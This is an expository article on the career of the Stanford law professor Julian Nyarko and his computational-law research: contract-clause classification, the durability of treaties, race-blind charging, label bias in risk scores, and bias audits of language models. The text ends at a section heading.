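# Julian Nyarko: career and research in computational law

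## Training, appointments and roles at Stanford

Julian Nyarko is a Professor of Law at Stanford Law School who uses statistics and artificial intelligence to study legal questions. He earned his law degree in Germany and his doctorate at Berkeley, where he trained in empirical social science. At Stanford he teaches contract law, co-chairs the law school's AI Initiative and directs liftlab, the Legal Innovation through Frontier Technology Lab, which builds and tests AI for legal services. He writes about the wording of contracts and treaties, racial bias in human and software decisions, and how well AI models do legal work.

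Law professors rarely have labs. In a 2026 podcast, Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI and the legal field*, Nyarko explained that doctoral students and postdocs keep a lab running, but most law schools are professional schools without doctoral programmes. He has to be inventive about staffing and sometimes borrows PhD students from other departments. Conversations with people in Silicon Valley and at law schools convinced him that a lab was worth the trouble. Everyone was excited about AI, he said, but most people didn't know what worked. They applied methods that did well on everyday language to law without knowing whether the methods needed changing first.

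### Computational law, NLP and language models

Nyarko's field is called computational law, a term with two meanings. One is the automation of legal reasoning, which is how Michael Genesereth defines the term in *What is Computational Law?* (2021), written for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics. His example is TurboTax, American software that calculates the tax due and fills in the forms from figures the user enters. Genesereth excludes legal databases such as Westlaw because they only retrieve documents, and a human specialist still has to work out what follows from them.

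Other scholars use the phrase for research that studies law with computational methods. *Computational Methods in Legal Analysis*, a review by Frankenreiter and Livermore (2020), has "computational law" as a keyword and covers what such tools can do for legal scholarship. CodeX calls this kind of research "legal analytics" instead. Nyarko is a computational lawyer in the research sense. Most of his papers measure features of legal texts or decisions, and few produce a program that applies rules to a client's case.

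Much of this work relies on natural language processing (NLP), which uses computers to extract information from ordinary text. Nyarko and the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter explained the mechanics in a 2023 book chapter, *Natural Language Processing in Legal Tech*. A program first turns text into numbers, then uses them to make a prediction, such as whether a lawyer would mark a document as privileged and withhold it from the other side in a lawsuit. The crudest way to get the numbers is to record which words occur. The chapter uses three sentences as an example: "We protect your data", "We safeguard your data" and "We expose your data". Together these contain six different words, so each sentence becomes a list of six ones and zeros. By that measure, "protect" is as far from "safeguard" as it is from "expose", so the method doesn't help interpret a privacy policy.

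Newer models learn what words mean from the words around them. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned by repeatedly predicting the next word in a text. A model that learns that "car" or "motorcycle" may follow "I was driving fast with my", but that "cat" will not, also learns without being told that a motorcycle is more like a car than like a cat. A large language model (LLM) is trained this way on very large amounts of text. Stanford HAI's *What is a Large Language Model (LLM)?* describes a neural network that has billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and can write text, answer questions, translate and produce code.

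### From Hamburg to Stanford

Nyarko gives these dates in *Julian Nyarko, CV* (2025):

| Years | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 2006–2011 | First Bar Exam, University of Hamburg (equivalent to the American J.D.) |
| 2011–2012 | LL.M., a master's degree in law, University of California, Berkeley |
| 2013–2018 | Ph.D. in Jurisprudence and Social Policy, University of California, Berkeley |
| 2018–2019 | Postdoctoral Fellow in Empirical Law and Economics, Columbia Law School |
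| 2019–2022 | Assistant Professor of Law, Stanford |
| 2022–2024 | Associate Professor of Law, Stanford |
| Since 2024 | Professor of Law, Stanford |

A German legal education offers little preparation for programming. Law is a combined undergraduate and graduate degree there, so students don't study another subject first, and Nyarko joked on Stanford Engineering's podcast that a German lawyer may never see an equation after high school. Hamburg offered law and economics, which uses economists' tools to examine legal rules, and this interested him in statistical methods. He described the Berkeley doctorate as a degree in "law and", with each student choosing the second subject. He chose economics and received solid training in statistics but none in computer science.

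Nyarko began programming around 2018 because the paper he would present when applying for professorships involved half a million company contracts, more than he could realistically read. He looked for methods, found natural language processing (NLP) and largely taught himself. He said computer science suits self-teaching because so much of its discussion happens online, where a beginner can copy someone's script and alter it.

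His postdoctoral adviser at Columbia was Eric Talley, a law professor with whom he has since written several articles. His CV and Stanford Law School's magazine date his assistant professorship from 2019, but according to the school's autumn 2020 profile, *Julian Nyarko*, he joined the faculty "in January", which would be January 2020. Perhaps he was appointed in 2019 and arrived the following January.

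In the 2020 profile, Nyarko said that Stanford attracted him partly because of the computational linguists Dan Jurafsky and Chris Manning and the ease of working across departments. He still presented himself mainly as a contracts scholar who wanted to know how new clauses emerge and spread. An official biography from his years as an assistant professor, on the page for Stanford Law School's *Legal Tech and the Future of Civil Justice*, also focuses on commercial and consumer contracts and treaties. His current biography lists artificial intelligence and algorithmic fairness alongside contract design.

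Nyarko is the sole author of only three of the 23 publications in his CV's main list, the latest of which came out in 2021. All four of his 2019 papers appeared in law journals or journals of law and economics. From 2023 on, the list includes papers at computer science conferences such as NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning.

### Stanford HAI, RegLab and the AI Initiative

Nyarko holds several posts outside the ordinary faculty ranks, and Stanford's own pages don't fully agree about them.

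The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) is a university-wide institute that funds and conducts AI research, teaches, and works on policy. Nyarko's CV lists HAI grants from before he held a role there, one from 2021 for studying the history of concepts and one from 2022 for contract technology. He dates his two HAI roles, associate director and senior fellow, from 2023. Stanford HAI's *Julian Nyarko* (2023), an interview published that November, introduces him as a new associate director. In it, he divided his work at HAI into three "buckets": using AI to make law more effective, adapting AI models to legal tasks and finding out whether they work, and fairness.

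Nyarko's Stanford HAI profile, *Julian Nyarko*, lists him as a senior fellow and associate director, and adds a fellowship at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. His Stanford Law School profile, also titled *Julian Nyarko*, lists only the senior fellowship. Either the school left out the associate directorship or he has given it up. An omission seems more likely because HAI's website still listed the title in November 2026, though profile pages can be out of date.

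He is also a faculty affiliate of the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which works with federal, state and local agencies to design and test data-driven policies and technology. The biography on RegLab's *Julian Nyarko* page lists him as both an associate professor and an associate director of HAI, so it must date from 2023 or 2024, but it gives no start date for the affiliation.

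The newest of these posts is at the Stanford Law AI Initiative, which Nyarko co-chairs with Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor. The initiative coordinates the AI work of the law school's centres, labs and clinics, brings AI into the curriculum, trains practising lawyers and policymakers, and handles relations with industry and government. Its affiliated organisations include liftlab and RegLab, while HAI is a separate institute of the university. Stanford Law School has since hired Irene Liu, a former technology executive and government trial attorney, as the initiative's executive director. The school called Nyarko co-chair in a press release on 15 September 2025, but his CV from the same month doesn't list the role, so he had probably only just taken it.

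### liftlab

Stanford Law School announced the lab's launch in that press release, *Stanford Law Unveils liftlab, a Groundbreaking AI Initiative* (2025), but Nyarko's CV lists him as its director from 2023. On the podcast he recalled that he and Megan Ma, the lab's executive director, had joined up a year or a year and a half earlier for a more concentrated research effort, which suggests late 2024 or 2025. The 2023 date may mark a plan or an internal appointment. Liftlab has been a public organisation with a staff and partners since 2025.

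Ma has a doctorate in law from Sciences Po in Paris and studies how lawyers work with generative AI. She was previously an associate director at CodeX, and Law360's *Stanford Names Director Of New Legal Innovation Lab* reported her appointment as co-founder and director of the new lab. She also teaches computational law at the law school and in Stanford's computer science department.

Where RegLab works with governments, liftlab concentrates on private legal services. It divides its research into four areas.

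Stanford Law School's Legal Innovation through Frontier Technology Lab (liftlab) looks for ways to measure the quality of legal work. Nyarko says that after a full quarter of teaching contracts, he and his students still can't say what makes a contract good, in part because no one knows. Without an answer, it is difficult to build an AI tool that drafts contracts or to judge whether one has succeeded. The lab notes that a tool may also score well on a test and still be of little use in practice, so it studies how lawyers and AI work together on complex jobs such as due diligence, the investigation that precedes a business deal.

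Nyarko is more interested in giving lawyers information they would otherwise lack than in speeding up work a junior lawyer could do, which is what most legal AI does. One liftlab tool uses thousands of court opinions about the meaning of contracts to find wording that has tended to end in disputes, so that drafters can avoid it. Another project, Legal Personas, tries to capture experienced lawyers' unwritten knowledge in a language model. For this project, Ma interviews senior lawyers in intensive sessions, which she calls "downloading their brains".

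If AI takes over the routine tasks that young lawyers used to learn from, they will need another way to develop judgment. The lab builds simulations for this purpose, including Atelier, which lets users practise cross-examination. Nyarko's study of how law professors rate AI answers to students' questions concerns both legal education and the evaluation of AI.

**Methods.** Nyarko calls this area "a grab bag". It includes techniques for finding patterns in large collections of legal texts. It also includes mechanistic interpretability, which means examining an AI model's internal workings to learn why it gives its answers. The lab has used mechanistic interpretability to look for the sources of racial bias in language models.

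The lab's founding advisers include Harvey, a legal technology company, and the law firms Cleary Gottlieb, Davis Wright Tremaine and Vorys. The law firm Three Crowns co-developed Atelier. These partners give the researchers access to practising lawyers, whom they need to learn what useful legal work looks like. But Harvey sells AI products to lawyers, and liftlab intends to evaluate products of that kind. The school says an independent academic mission guides the research. Nyarko argued in *Law, Disrupted*, a 2026 Stanford Law School magazine feature, that universities have different incentives from vendors and that academic integrity is their most valuable asset. He added that he wouldn't want to evaluate the tools separately from the people who use them. That is a reasonable argument for involving law firms, but a weaker one for having a vendor among the advisers, where the safeguard would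 have to be open methods and published results.

Some of the lab's work is for non-paying clients. The lab and the law school's Immigrants' Rights Clinic are building an AI agent that takes calls and texts from people seeking help and asks the first screening questions in their own language. The clinic's lawyers still do the legal work.

### Collaborators

Nyarko's most frequent co-author is Sharad Goel, who co-wrote seven of the 23 publications on his CV, nearly all of them about fairness or criminal justice. When they began working together, Goel was an assistant professor in Stanford's engineering school and ran the Stanford Computational Policy Lab, which he had founded. In 2020 he told Stanford Law School that Nyarko was "the relatively rare person" with both technical skill and a sense of how to apply it to policy problems. He added that they don't always agree.

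Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, is the founding director of RegLab and a senior fellow at HAI. He and Nyarko have worked together on tests of legal AI and on a system that uses a language model to route citizens' tips to the right part of the US Environmental Protection Agency. In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a collection of papers on law and AI that they edited with Manning, one of the linguists who had drawn Nyarko to Stanford, and Vanessa Parli of HAI.

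Neel Guha earned a law degree and a computer science doctorate at Stanford and is now an associate professor at Columbia Law School, according to Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026). He led LegalBench, a large set of legal reasoning tasks for language models, and Nyarko was a co-author.

Nyarko and Sarath Sanga devised a statistical test for the meaning of disputed legal language, and they have been studying the labour contracts of Black workers in the South after the American Civil War. Alejandro Salinas was Nyarko's co-author on an audit that looked for race and gender bias in language models' answers, and on a later attempt to remove such bias from inside a model.

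## Contracts, treaties and constitutional debate read by computer

American public companies must file their "material" contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These are contracts outside the ordinary course of business that a reasonable shareholder would consider important, such as loans, mergers and chief executives' pay deals. As a doctoral student, Nyarko downloaded 780,689 agreements that companies had filed between 2000 and 2016. He removed duplicates and amendments, which left 507,852 contracts from 18,641 companies.

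Two papers came out of this collection. In *We'll See You in . . . Court!* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), Nyarko examined how often international contracts send disputes to arbitration, a private procedure in which the parties pay someone other than a judge to decide. While working on it, he noticed that most of the contracts didn't say where to settle a dispute. The second paper, *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts* (2021), tries to explain why. Both are chapters of his dissertation, *Empirical Essays on the Enforcement of Domestic and International Contracts* (2018).

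The second paper was almost certainly the job-market paper that led him to learn programming. The acknowledgements in its 2019 draft list workshop audiences at the Columbia, Stanford and Chicago law schools, the kind of audience job candidates present to. Those in the arbitration draft list only individual colleagues and conference participants.

### Turning contracts into data

Both papers depend on finding forum selection clauses, which name the court or the type of arbitration that will handle a dispute. Nyarko (2019), in *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, describes how he found them:

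1. He split every contract into paragraphs and drew a random sample of 48,949.
2. He read the sample and marked each paragraph 1 if it contained a forum clause and 0 if it didn't.
3. He set aside a random fifth of the paragraphs and trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on the rest.
4. He ran the classifier on the fifth it had never seen and compared its answers with his own.

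Once the error rate was acceptable, he could let the program label the remaining contracts and analyse the labels with ordinary statistics. (The 2018 draft puts the hand-marked sample at 5,226 paragraphs but reports the same accuracy. He may have enlarged the sample, or one of the figures may be wrong.)

The program was a naive Bayes classifier. For a paragraph with words w₁ to wₙ, it computes a score for each category:

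P(category) × P(w₁ | category) × … × P(wₙ | category)

It then picks the category with the higher score. A word like "jurisdiction" raises the score for "forum clause" because it is common in such clauses and rare elsewhere. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others.

The classifier labelled 99.88% of paragraphs correctly, but high accuracy is easy to achieve when forum clauses are rare. If 99 paragraphs in 100 contain no forum clause, a program that labels every paragraph "no" is right 99% of the time and finds nothing. Nyarko therefore also reported precision, the share of flagged paragraphs that were forum clauses (0.89), and recall, the share of forum clauses that the program found (0.94). These errors are small enough for measuring broad patterns, but anyone relying on the label of a single contract should still read the contract.

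### Arbitration in international contracts

Estimates of arbitration's share of international business ranged from 15% to 90%, although many commentators believed that it dominated. Even two careful studies of SEC filings differed, with one finding arbitration clauses in 20% of 272 international contracts and the other in 61% of 136.

Nyarko found arbitration clauses in 25% of international contracts and clauses choosing courts in 34%. The 34% appears to be an error, because in the draft paper's breakdown by industry, the share with a court clause never falls below 41%. The overall figure is probably about 44%, which would strengthen his conclusion that international contracts choose courts more often than arbitration.

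He then tested three common explanations for why companies would prefer arbitration. One is that arbitration is more flexible and therefore more efficient. The popularity of courts counts against this if companies choose what suits them, but American companies might be forcing American courts on their foreign partners. In that case, an American company would reuse its favourite clause across deals, while a foreign company's clauses would change with each partner. Nyarko scored how similar each company's clauses were to one another, from 0 to 1. Both groups averaged about 0.5, so he found no sign of American companies imposing their choice of court.

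Court clauses and arbitration clauses both become more common when a deal crosses a border. Arbitration clauses rise by 4 or 5 percentage points and court clauses by 4 to 16, depending on the statistical controls. This does not fit another explanation, that companies fear bias in each other's home courts, because companies with that fear would be expected to replace court clauses with arbitration clauses.

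Nyarko found more support for the third explanation, enforcement. A New York judgment is of little use if the losing company's assets are in a country whose courts ignore it. For arbitrators' decisions, a treaty called the New York Convention limits how far national courts may review them. Nyarko compared contracts using the World Bank's rule-of-law ratings and an index of judicial independence. Of American companies' contracts with British partners, 20% had arbitration clauses and 53% had court clauses. With Chinese partners, the figures were 42% and 25%. After controls, arbitration was the more likely choice only when the partner's country fell below about the 13th percentile for institutional quality.

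Nyarko concluded that arbitration is a second-best option for deals where a partner's courts may not enforce a judgment. His ratings don't measure enforcement directly, and a low score could also mean that trials there are unfair. He answered that a company worried only about the trial could name an American court instead.

Nyarko found arbitration clauses in 23% of merger and acquisition contracts and used this against the idea that companies avoid arbitration when the stakes are high. But merger contracts often send only a narrow question, such as a price adjustment, to an outside accountant. Without separating these clauses from ones covering the whole agreement, the 23% figure may overstate how often merging companies really choose arbitration. In *A Love Letter to M&A Practice in Delaware's Court of Chancery*, Hoffman describes a later project that separated the two kinds by hand, starting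 from 7,928 merger agreements that Nyarko and three colleagues had collected.

### Why contracts have gaps

About 75% of the SEC contracts specify which state's or country's law applies, but only 44% specify where the parties can bring a dispute. The omission can be expensive. The phone company Sprint promised its regional affiliates that it wouldn't compete with them, but the contracts didn't specify a court. When Sprint announced a merger with Nextel in 2004, affiliates sued in both Delaware and Illinois. Sprint eventually bought eight of its ten affiliates to end the litigation, paying $4.3 billion for the largest.

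Nyarko's explanation is that lawyers copy from templates. He gives the example of Huron, a consulting group that bought three companies for $30 million to $65 million each. A different law firm represented each seller, yet the three contracts were nearly identical, down to the font and the unusual heading "Applicable Law", and none had a forum clause. The same lawyer represented Huron in all three deals and had apparently used one template.

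To see whether this was typical, Nyarko asked three questions of the full collection:

- Does the clause follow the company or its law firm? He compared contracts with the same parties but different outside lawyers. He also used the collapse of several law firms, which forced clients to find new lawyers for reasons unrelated to any particular deal.
- Do the lawyers bargain over it? He identified which firm had supplied the first draft and checked whether the other firm's habits had any influence on the final contract.
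- Do templates change when the law does? Supreme Court decisions had altered where a plaintiff could sue if the contract was silent, and with them the costs and benefits of leaving the clause out.

The law firm's template almost entirely explained whether a clause was present. The receiving firm's past practice had no measurable effect, and templates didn't change in response to the court decisions. In *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, Nyarko (2021) calls this a "distinct apathy" towards planning for disputes.

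Earlier researchers had found "sticky" terms of this kind mainly in bonds, where lawyers copied technical clauses that few of them understood. Stickiness is harder to excuse in the forum clauses Nyarko studied because they are simple to understand, as he pointed out in a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2019). He also studied whether contracts had a forum clause at all, so the difficulty of finding perfect wording can't explain the result.

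A review in the online journal Jotwell notes that some scholars have built a theory of contract law on the assumption that commercial parties are competent and write the contract that gives them the greatest joint benefit. Default rules, which apply when a contract doesn't address an issue, would then hardly matter, since the parties would replace any that didn't suit them. Nyarko's results suggest that large companies with expensive lawyers often leave those rules in place without thinking about them. Courts and legislators therefore have a reason to get the defaults right, and scholars can't assume that a clause is efficient because it is common.

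That last point weakens part of his arbitration paper, which took the popularity of court clauses as evidence that companies find courts more efficient. If lawyers copy the clauses from templates, their popularity reflects law firms' habits more than efficiency. The link between arbitration and weak foreign courts is also harder to interpret, since lawyers who never adjust the clause wouldn't be responding to the partner's country. Firms that handle many Chinese deals may have different templates, but that would need a separate test.

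The evidence that templates drive whether contracts include the clause is stronger than the evidence that leaving it out hurts clients. Most contracts never lead to a lawsuit, so a busy lawyer might reasonably spend the time on something else. Nyarko replies that omitting the clause creates uncertainty and that no existing theory explains why parties would prefer it. The Sprint case shows that the cost can be huge, but not how often that happens.

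This also matters for judges, who usually try to work out what the parties meant, because the parties may never have had a shared intention behind a forum clause. Credit Slips' *Anderson and Nyarko's Cool New Papers on Contract Evolution* (2019) calls the implications for contract interpretation "considerable".

Nyarko later studied how contract terms change. *Contractual Evolution* (2022), written with Matthew Jennejohn and Eric Talley, proposes a theory in which lawyers learn from one deal to the next. According to the abstract in the University of Chicago Law Review's *Contract Law* listing, efficiency also plays a role, so the theory allows for templates to improve over time.

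### A public collection of contracts

SEC filings are public, but the contracts in them are unlabelled and mixed in with other attachments. *The Material Contracts Corpus* (Adelson and Nyarko, 2025) describes a free, searchable collection of 1,038,766 of these contracts from 2000 to 2023, sorted by type and linked to the companies that signed them.

The method is a modern version of the one Nyarko used as a student. He and Peter Adelson labelled 1,993 contracts by hand and used them to adapt LLaMA-2, an open language model, to sort contracts into eight categories. The adapted model was right 95% of the time. It did best on employment contracts and worst on the leftover category "Other", where it found only 74% of the contracts that belonged there. A simple keyword search worked better than a language model for spotting amendments and terminations.

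The collection also shows that contracts have become longer and harder to read since 2000. Some of its contracts are duplicates because Adelson and Nyarko removed repeated links but not repeated texts, so anyone counting clauses has to decide how to handle the duplicates.

### Do treaties last longer?

Nyarko's dissertation also covers agreements between countries. The United States can enter a binding international agreement in more than one way. A treaty, in the sense of the US Constitution, needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate (Congressional Research Service, 2015). A congressional-executive agreement needs only ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress to authorise the president to act. Galbraith, in *From Treaties to International Commitments*, notes that the country uses such alternatives far more often than treaties. Some scholars wanted to abandon the treaty because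 congressional-executive agreements seemed easier to approve and at least as reliable.

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko tested the claim about reliability by comparing how long each kind of agreement lasted. He tracked agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012 in *Treaties in Force*, the government's regularly updated list, and counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list.

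Many agreements were still in force when the data stopped, so he couldn't simply average their lifespans. He used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends. One of his models, the Cox model, has this form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βT + γX)

Here h(t) is the risk that an agreement ends at age t, given that it has lasted that long, and h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age. T is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and X is other characteristics, such as which president was in office. If β is negative, treaties are less likely than executive agreements to end at any age. The model assumes that this advantage stays proportionally constant over time, and Nyarko's dissertation includes plots to check the assumption. He also fitted a second model suited to data recorded yearly, and ran a check that excluded agreements presidents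 had made on their own authority.

Treaties did last longer. Nyarko's explanation is that a president who makes the political effort to win over two-thirds of the Senate shows other countries that the promise is serious. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a Cambridge University Press blog post about the article, compares a treaty to a "pinky promise". Without treaties, Nyarko argues, American negotiators would lose a way to signal commitment and might get fewer agreements or worse terms.

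The *American Journal of International Law* held an online symposium on the article in May 2019, with an introduction by Cohen (2019). In *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, Swaine compared treaties to a $2,000 kitchen knife from a company that sells a similar one for $100, and asked why anyone would pay more when there is a near substitute. In his subtitle, he described the virtue of treaties as only "potential".

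Koremenos (2019) observed that survival on the government's list is a proxy for durability. The proxy is imperfect because an agreement may disappear when the project it governed is finished or a better agreement replaces it, as well as when a country breaks its promise. A treaty that everyone ignores can also stay on the list for decades.

Presidents may also save treaties for commitments they already expect to last, and no control variable measures that private expectation. This selection problem would defeat a claim that Senate approval itself makes agreements last. It weakens Nyarko's argument less, because he treats the choice of a treaty as a signal, and a signal works when serious negotiators choose it and others don't. But the data can't show that foreign governments read the signal that way, or that they would offer worse terms without it.

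### Disputed words and constitutional debate

Lawyers often argue about whether two groups mean the same thing by a word. *A Statistical Test for Legal Interpretation* (2022), by Nyarko and Sarath Sanga, offers a way to test this. The test starts from the null hypothesis that both groups give the word the same meaning, then measures how differently they use it. A difference too large to attribute to chance is evidence against that hypothesis. Nyarko and Sanga compared judges with laypeople and found significant differences in how they understood "reasonable" and "consent". A judge who tells a jury to decide what was reasonable may therefore mean something different from what the jurors understand. The test can detect such a difference, but the court still has to decide whose meaning the law should follow.

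*A Computational Analysis of Constitutional Polarization* (2019), which Nyarko wrote with David Pozen and Eric Talley, examines how politicians talked about the Constitution in congressional speeches from 1873 to 2016. They found that Republicans and Democrats had grown further apart in their constitutional language over the previous four decades, and faster than in their language on other subjects. Stanford Law School describes the article as the first to use computational methods to study the partisan structure of constitutional debate outside the courts.

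### What documents can't show

The main strength of these studies is their coverage. Earlier arbitration researchers had a few hundred contracts between them and got results 41 percentage points apart. Nyarko could count clauses in every material contract on file and compare industries, countries and years. But his data include only important contracts with some American connection, so they offer little evidence about, for example, a small German firm buying parts from Poland.

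It is harder to tell why a contract lacks a forum clause, because the SEC receives the signed contract without the emails and phone calls behind it. If two lawyers discussed the forum, failed to agree and left the clause out, the contract would look the same as if neither had thought about it. Interviews with the drafters could help distinguish the two cases.

A pattern in documents also does not prove that a clause changed what happened later. Nyarko gives an example from federal court records. Plaintiffs in contract cases won 82% of the time when the case stayed where they had filed it, but only 54% when the defendant had succeeded in moving it. The choice of court may not explain the whole 28-percentage-point difference, because plaintiffs with weak cases may be more likely to try an unusual court, and they would lose more often anywhere.

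## Measuring bias in human decisions and in language models

American law recognises two kinds of discrimination, and Nyarko has studied both. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or gender. On Stanford Engineering's podcast, he gave the example of a language model that suggests a lower offer for a car when the seller is named Jamal Washington than when the seller is named Peter Smith.

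A practice has a disparate impact when it burdens a protected group more than others and its purpose doesn't justify the difference. If Meta requires an engineering degree for a software job, it excludes a larger share of Black applicants, but it can argue that the job calls for technical knowledge. Police may have a weaker defence for stopping drivers over minor traffic violations. They hope the stops prevent violent crime, but a colleague of Nyarko's who studied one police department found no evidence of this, and the stops fell disproportionately on minorities.

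The US Constitution generally forbids disparate treatment by government, and statutes forbid it in most private decisions. Disparate impact is illegal only in certain areas, such as employment, credit and housing (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, *What's in a Name?*, 2024). Nyarko thinks it deserves attention even where it is legal. If a policy doesn't work and harms minorities, he said on the podcast, officials should consider changing it whether or not they intended the harm. He called this "normatively not very controversial", which is fair for a policy that achieves nothing. It is harder to decide what to do about traffic stops that prevent some violence but fall mostly on minorities.

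### Hiding race from prosecutors

In 2019 a large district attorney's office began a trial of software that hides a suspect's race from the prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges. Nyarko and Sharad Goel were among its designers. Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues (2021), in *Blind Justice*, describe how it worked:

1. On the first workday morning after a suspect's booking into jail, the prosecutor receives a masked police report, the proposed charges and basic facts such as the suspect's age, sex and height.
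2. The prosecutor chooses "charge", "probably charge", "probably discharge" or "discharge" and adds a short comment.
3. A day or two later, the same prosecutor reviews all the evidence, including the original report and any photos or video, and makes the final decision.
4. If the two decisions differ, the prosecutor has to explain why in writing.

The software masks mentions of race, physical details such as hair and eye colour, people's names, and locations. It also masks police officers' names, since a prosecutor may remember which neighbourhood an officer works in. It combines fixed search rules with named entity recognition, an NLP technique for finding people and places in text. The rules have to distinguish "Black male" from "black jacket", and street names from ordinary words. Each person gets a label, such as "Victim 1", so the prosecutor can still follow who did what.

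To test the masking, a member of the research team read pairs of masked reports, exactly one of which involved a Black suspect, and tried to pick it out. The reader was right 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Masking could not be expected to reduce this to 50%, because prosecutors have to know the alleged crime, and a computer model given only that information scored 63% on an equivalent measure. A model given the full reports scored 92%. A model given the masked reports and basic case facts scored 75%, so some clues to race remained that the human reader had missed.

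Masking made little difference to charging. Prosecutors charged 57% of cases with a masked review and 52% of those without. After adjustment for differences between the cases, the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with masking, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 1.4. The office had shown little sign of treating races differently before the trial, so there may have been little bias to remove. Nyarko had described the system as "in turn mitigating racial bias" in a 2020 Stanford Law School profile, but the published results don't show this effect.

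The trial was also small, with just over 400 masked reviews, and cases weren't assigned entirely at random because a supervisor could reassign them. The masked decision is only provisional. By the paper's counts, prosecutors reversed it in 144 of 416 cases, usually by dropping a case they had expected to charge. They may have had good reasons, but they knew the suspect's race by then, and the only safeguard against bias was the written explanation.

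### California's race-blind charging law

California now requires race-blind charging under Assembly Bill 2778, which the legislature passed in 2022. Prosecutors had to comply from 1 January 2025, except in some types of case. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Race-Blind Charging Guidelines for Prosecutors* (2024) introduced the state's guidelines, which set out a two-step review much like the one in the trial.

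Compliance has been uneven. The Yolo County District Attorney's Office had already built the Stanford software into its case management system. Katz (2025), in *Implementation of Race-Blind Charging*, told Los Angeles County prosecutors that their system would include masking by early March 2025. The San Bernardino County District Attorney started with one police agency's cases and a tool based on OpenAI's models. Law360 reported in July 2025 that San Francisco's district attorney said her office couldn't start without about $1.4 million for software and some seven extra staff. The Computational Policy Lab, Goel's group, nevertheless lists San Francisco as one of its two pilot sites. Three local governments have brought a claim over the law before the Commission on State Mandates, which decides whether California must reimburse such costs. The commission scheduled a hearing for August 2026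 (*Race-Blind Charging*, 2026).

The law took effect before anyone had shown that masking reduces bias in charging. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2023), the registration for a much larger trial, describes a plan to randomise about 49,000 cases at five sites. A trial of that size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect if masking removed most of a 2.75-percentage-point racial gap in charging. Arnold Ventures, which funds the research, describes a trial with up to a dozen offices in Missouri, Washington and California. The registry entry was last updated in December 2024, a month before the trial's planned start, so it contains no results. The new law may make it harder to find unmasked cases in California for comparison.

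Even perfect masking would not prevent disparate impact. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues themselves give the example of crack and powder cocaine. Prosecutors tend to be more lenient about powder, and minorities make up a larger share of crack users, so charging crack cases more often would burden minorities even if prosecutors never learned a suspect's race. *Justice without Sight?*, a critique of the law published in a University of Miami journal, makes the related objection that masking can't undo bias in what happened before the case reached the prosecutor.

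### When more data makes a score worse

Judges often use risk scores to help decide whom to keep in jail before trial. The scores are meant to estimate future crime, but developers train them to predict arrests because nobody has a record of every crime. This creates label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding predictors can make a score with label bias worse, although many statisticians would include every available predictor on the theory that useless ones do no harm.

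Here is an example with invented numbers. Ana and Ben each have two past arrests. Police make an arrest for one in two offences in Ana's neighbourhood, which has many police, and for one in four in Ben's. Suppose that where people live doesn't affect how much crime they commit, that people in this group commit an average of six offences a year, and that each person's number of offences moves halfway back to that average the next year.

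| | Ana (many police) | Ben (few police) |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A score based only on past arrests rates Ana and Ben the same. A score that also uses neighbourhood predicts arrests better but rates Ana as the greater risk, although Ben will probably commit more crimes.

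The general rule uses Y for the true outcome (crime), Y′ for the recorded one (arrest), Z for the extra predictor and X for the predictors already in the model. For a model that is linear in Z, leave Z out if

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

Among people with the same X, Z is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse. If arrests differed from crime only by random noise, extra information would generally help, in line with the usual advice.

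Nobody can calculate the covariance with true crime, because that would require the missing data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the rule on 25,918 felony arrest cases with real rearrests, but had to simulate the offences. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped under some assumptions about crime and hurt under others. To use the rule, a developer therefore needs a theory of how neighbourhood, policing and crime are related.

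Their health-care example is stronger evidence because it includes a measure of real need. Hospitals use scores to choose patients for extra care, and the scores often predict medical spending. Black patients tend to have lower spending than equally sick white patients because they have less access to care. The researchers removed past spending and demographic details, which cut the predictors from 150 to 128. Choosing patients with the new score identified more high-need patients at every programme size and enrolled more Black patients. The data were a synthetic copy of real records; the original researchers had released the copy to protect privacy.

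### Detention and missed court dates

Because a judge's decision to detain someone follows several earlier decisions by other people, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2023) examined the whole process in *Racial bias as a multi‐stage, multi‐actor problem*. In the jurisdiction they studied, the pretrial services agency recommended detention more often for Black defendants than for white defendants of similar risk, but Grossman and colleagues found no evidence that this carried over into release rates. Standard tests for disparate treatment gave weaker evidence of discrimination than their wider analysis did. Nyarko said on the podcast that he and his colleagues had noticed a possible source of disparities while working with courts on the detention process.

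Some people go to jail only because they missed a court date. In *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the Santa Clara County public defender to receive text message reminders or no reminders. Courts issued warrants over missed dates for 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of those with them, about one fewer warrant for every 42 people who got the texts. The share of clients jailed for missed dates, 6.6% without reminders, fell by a similar proportion. Of the criminal justice studies here, this one gives the clearest evidence that an intervention changed what happened to people.

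### An audit of names

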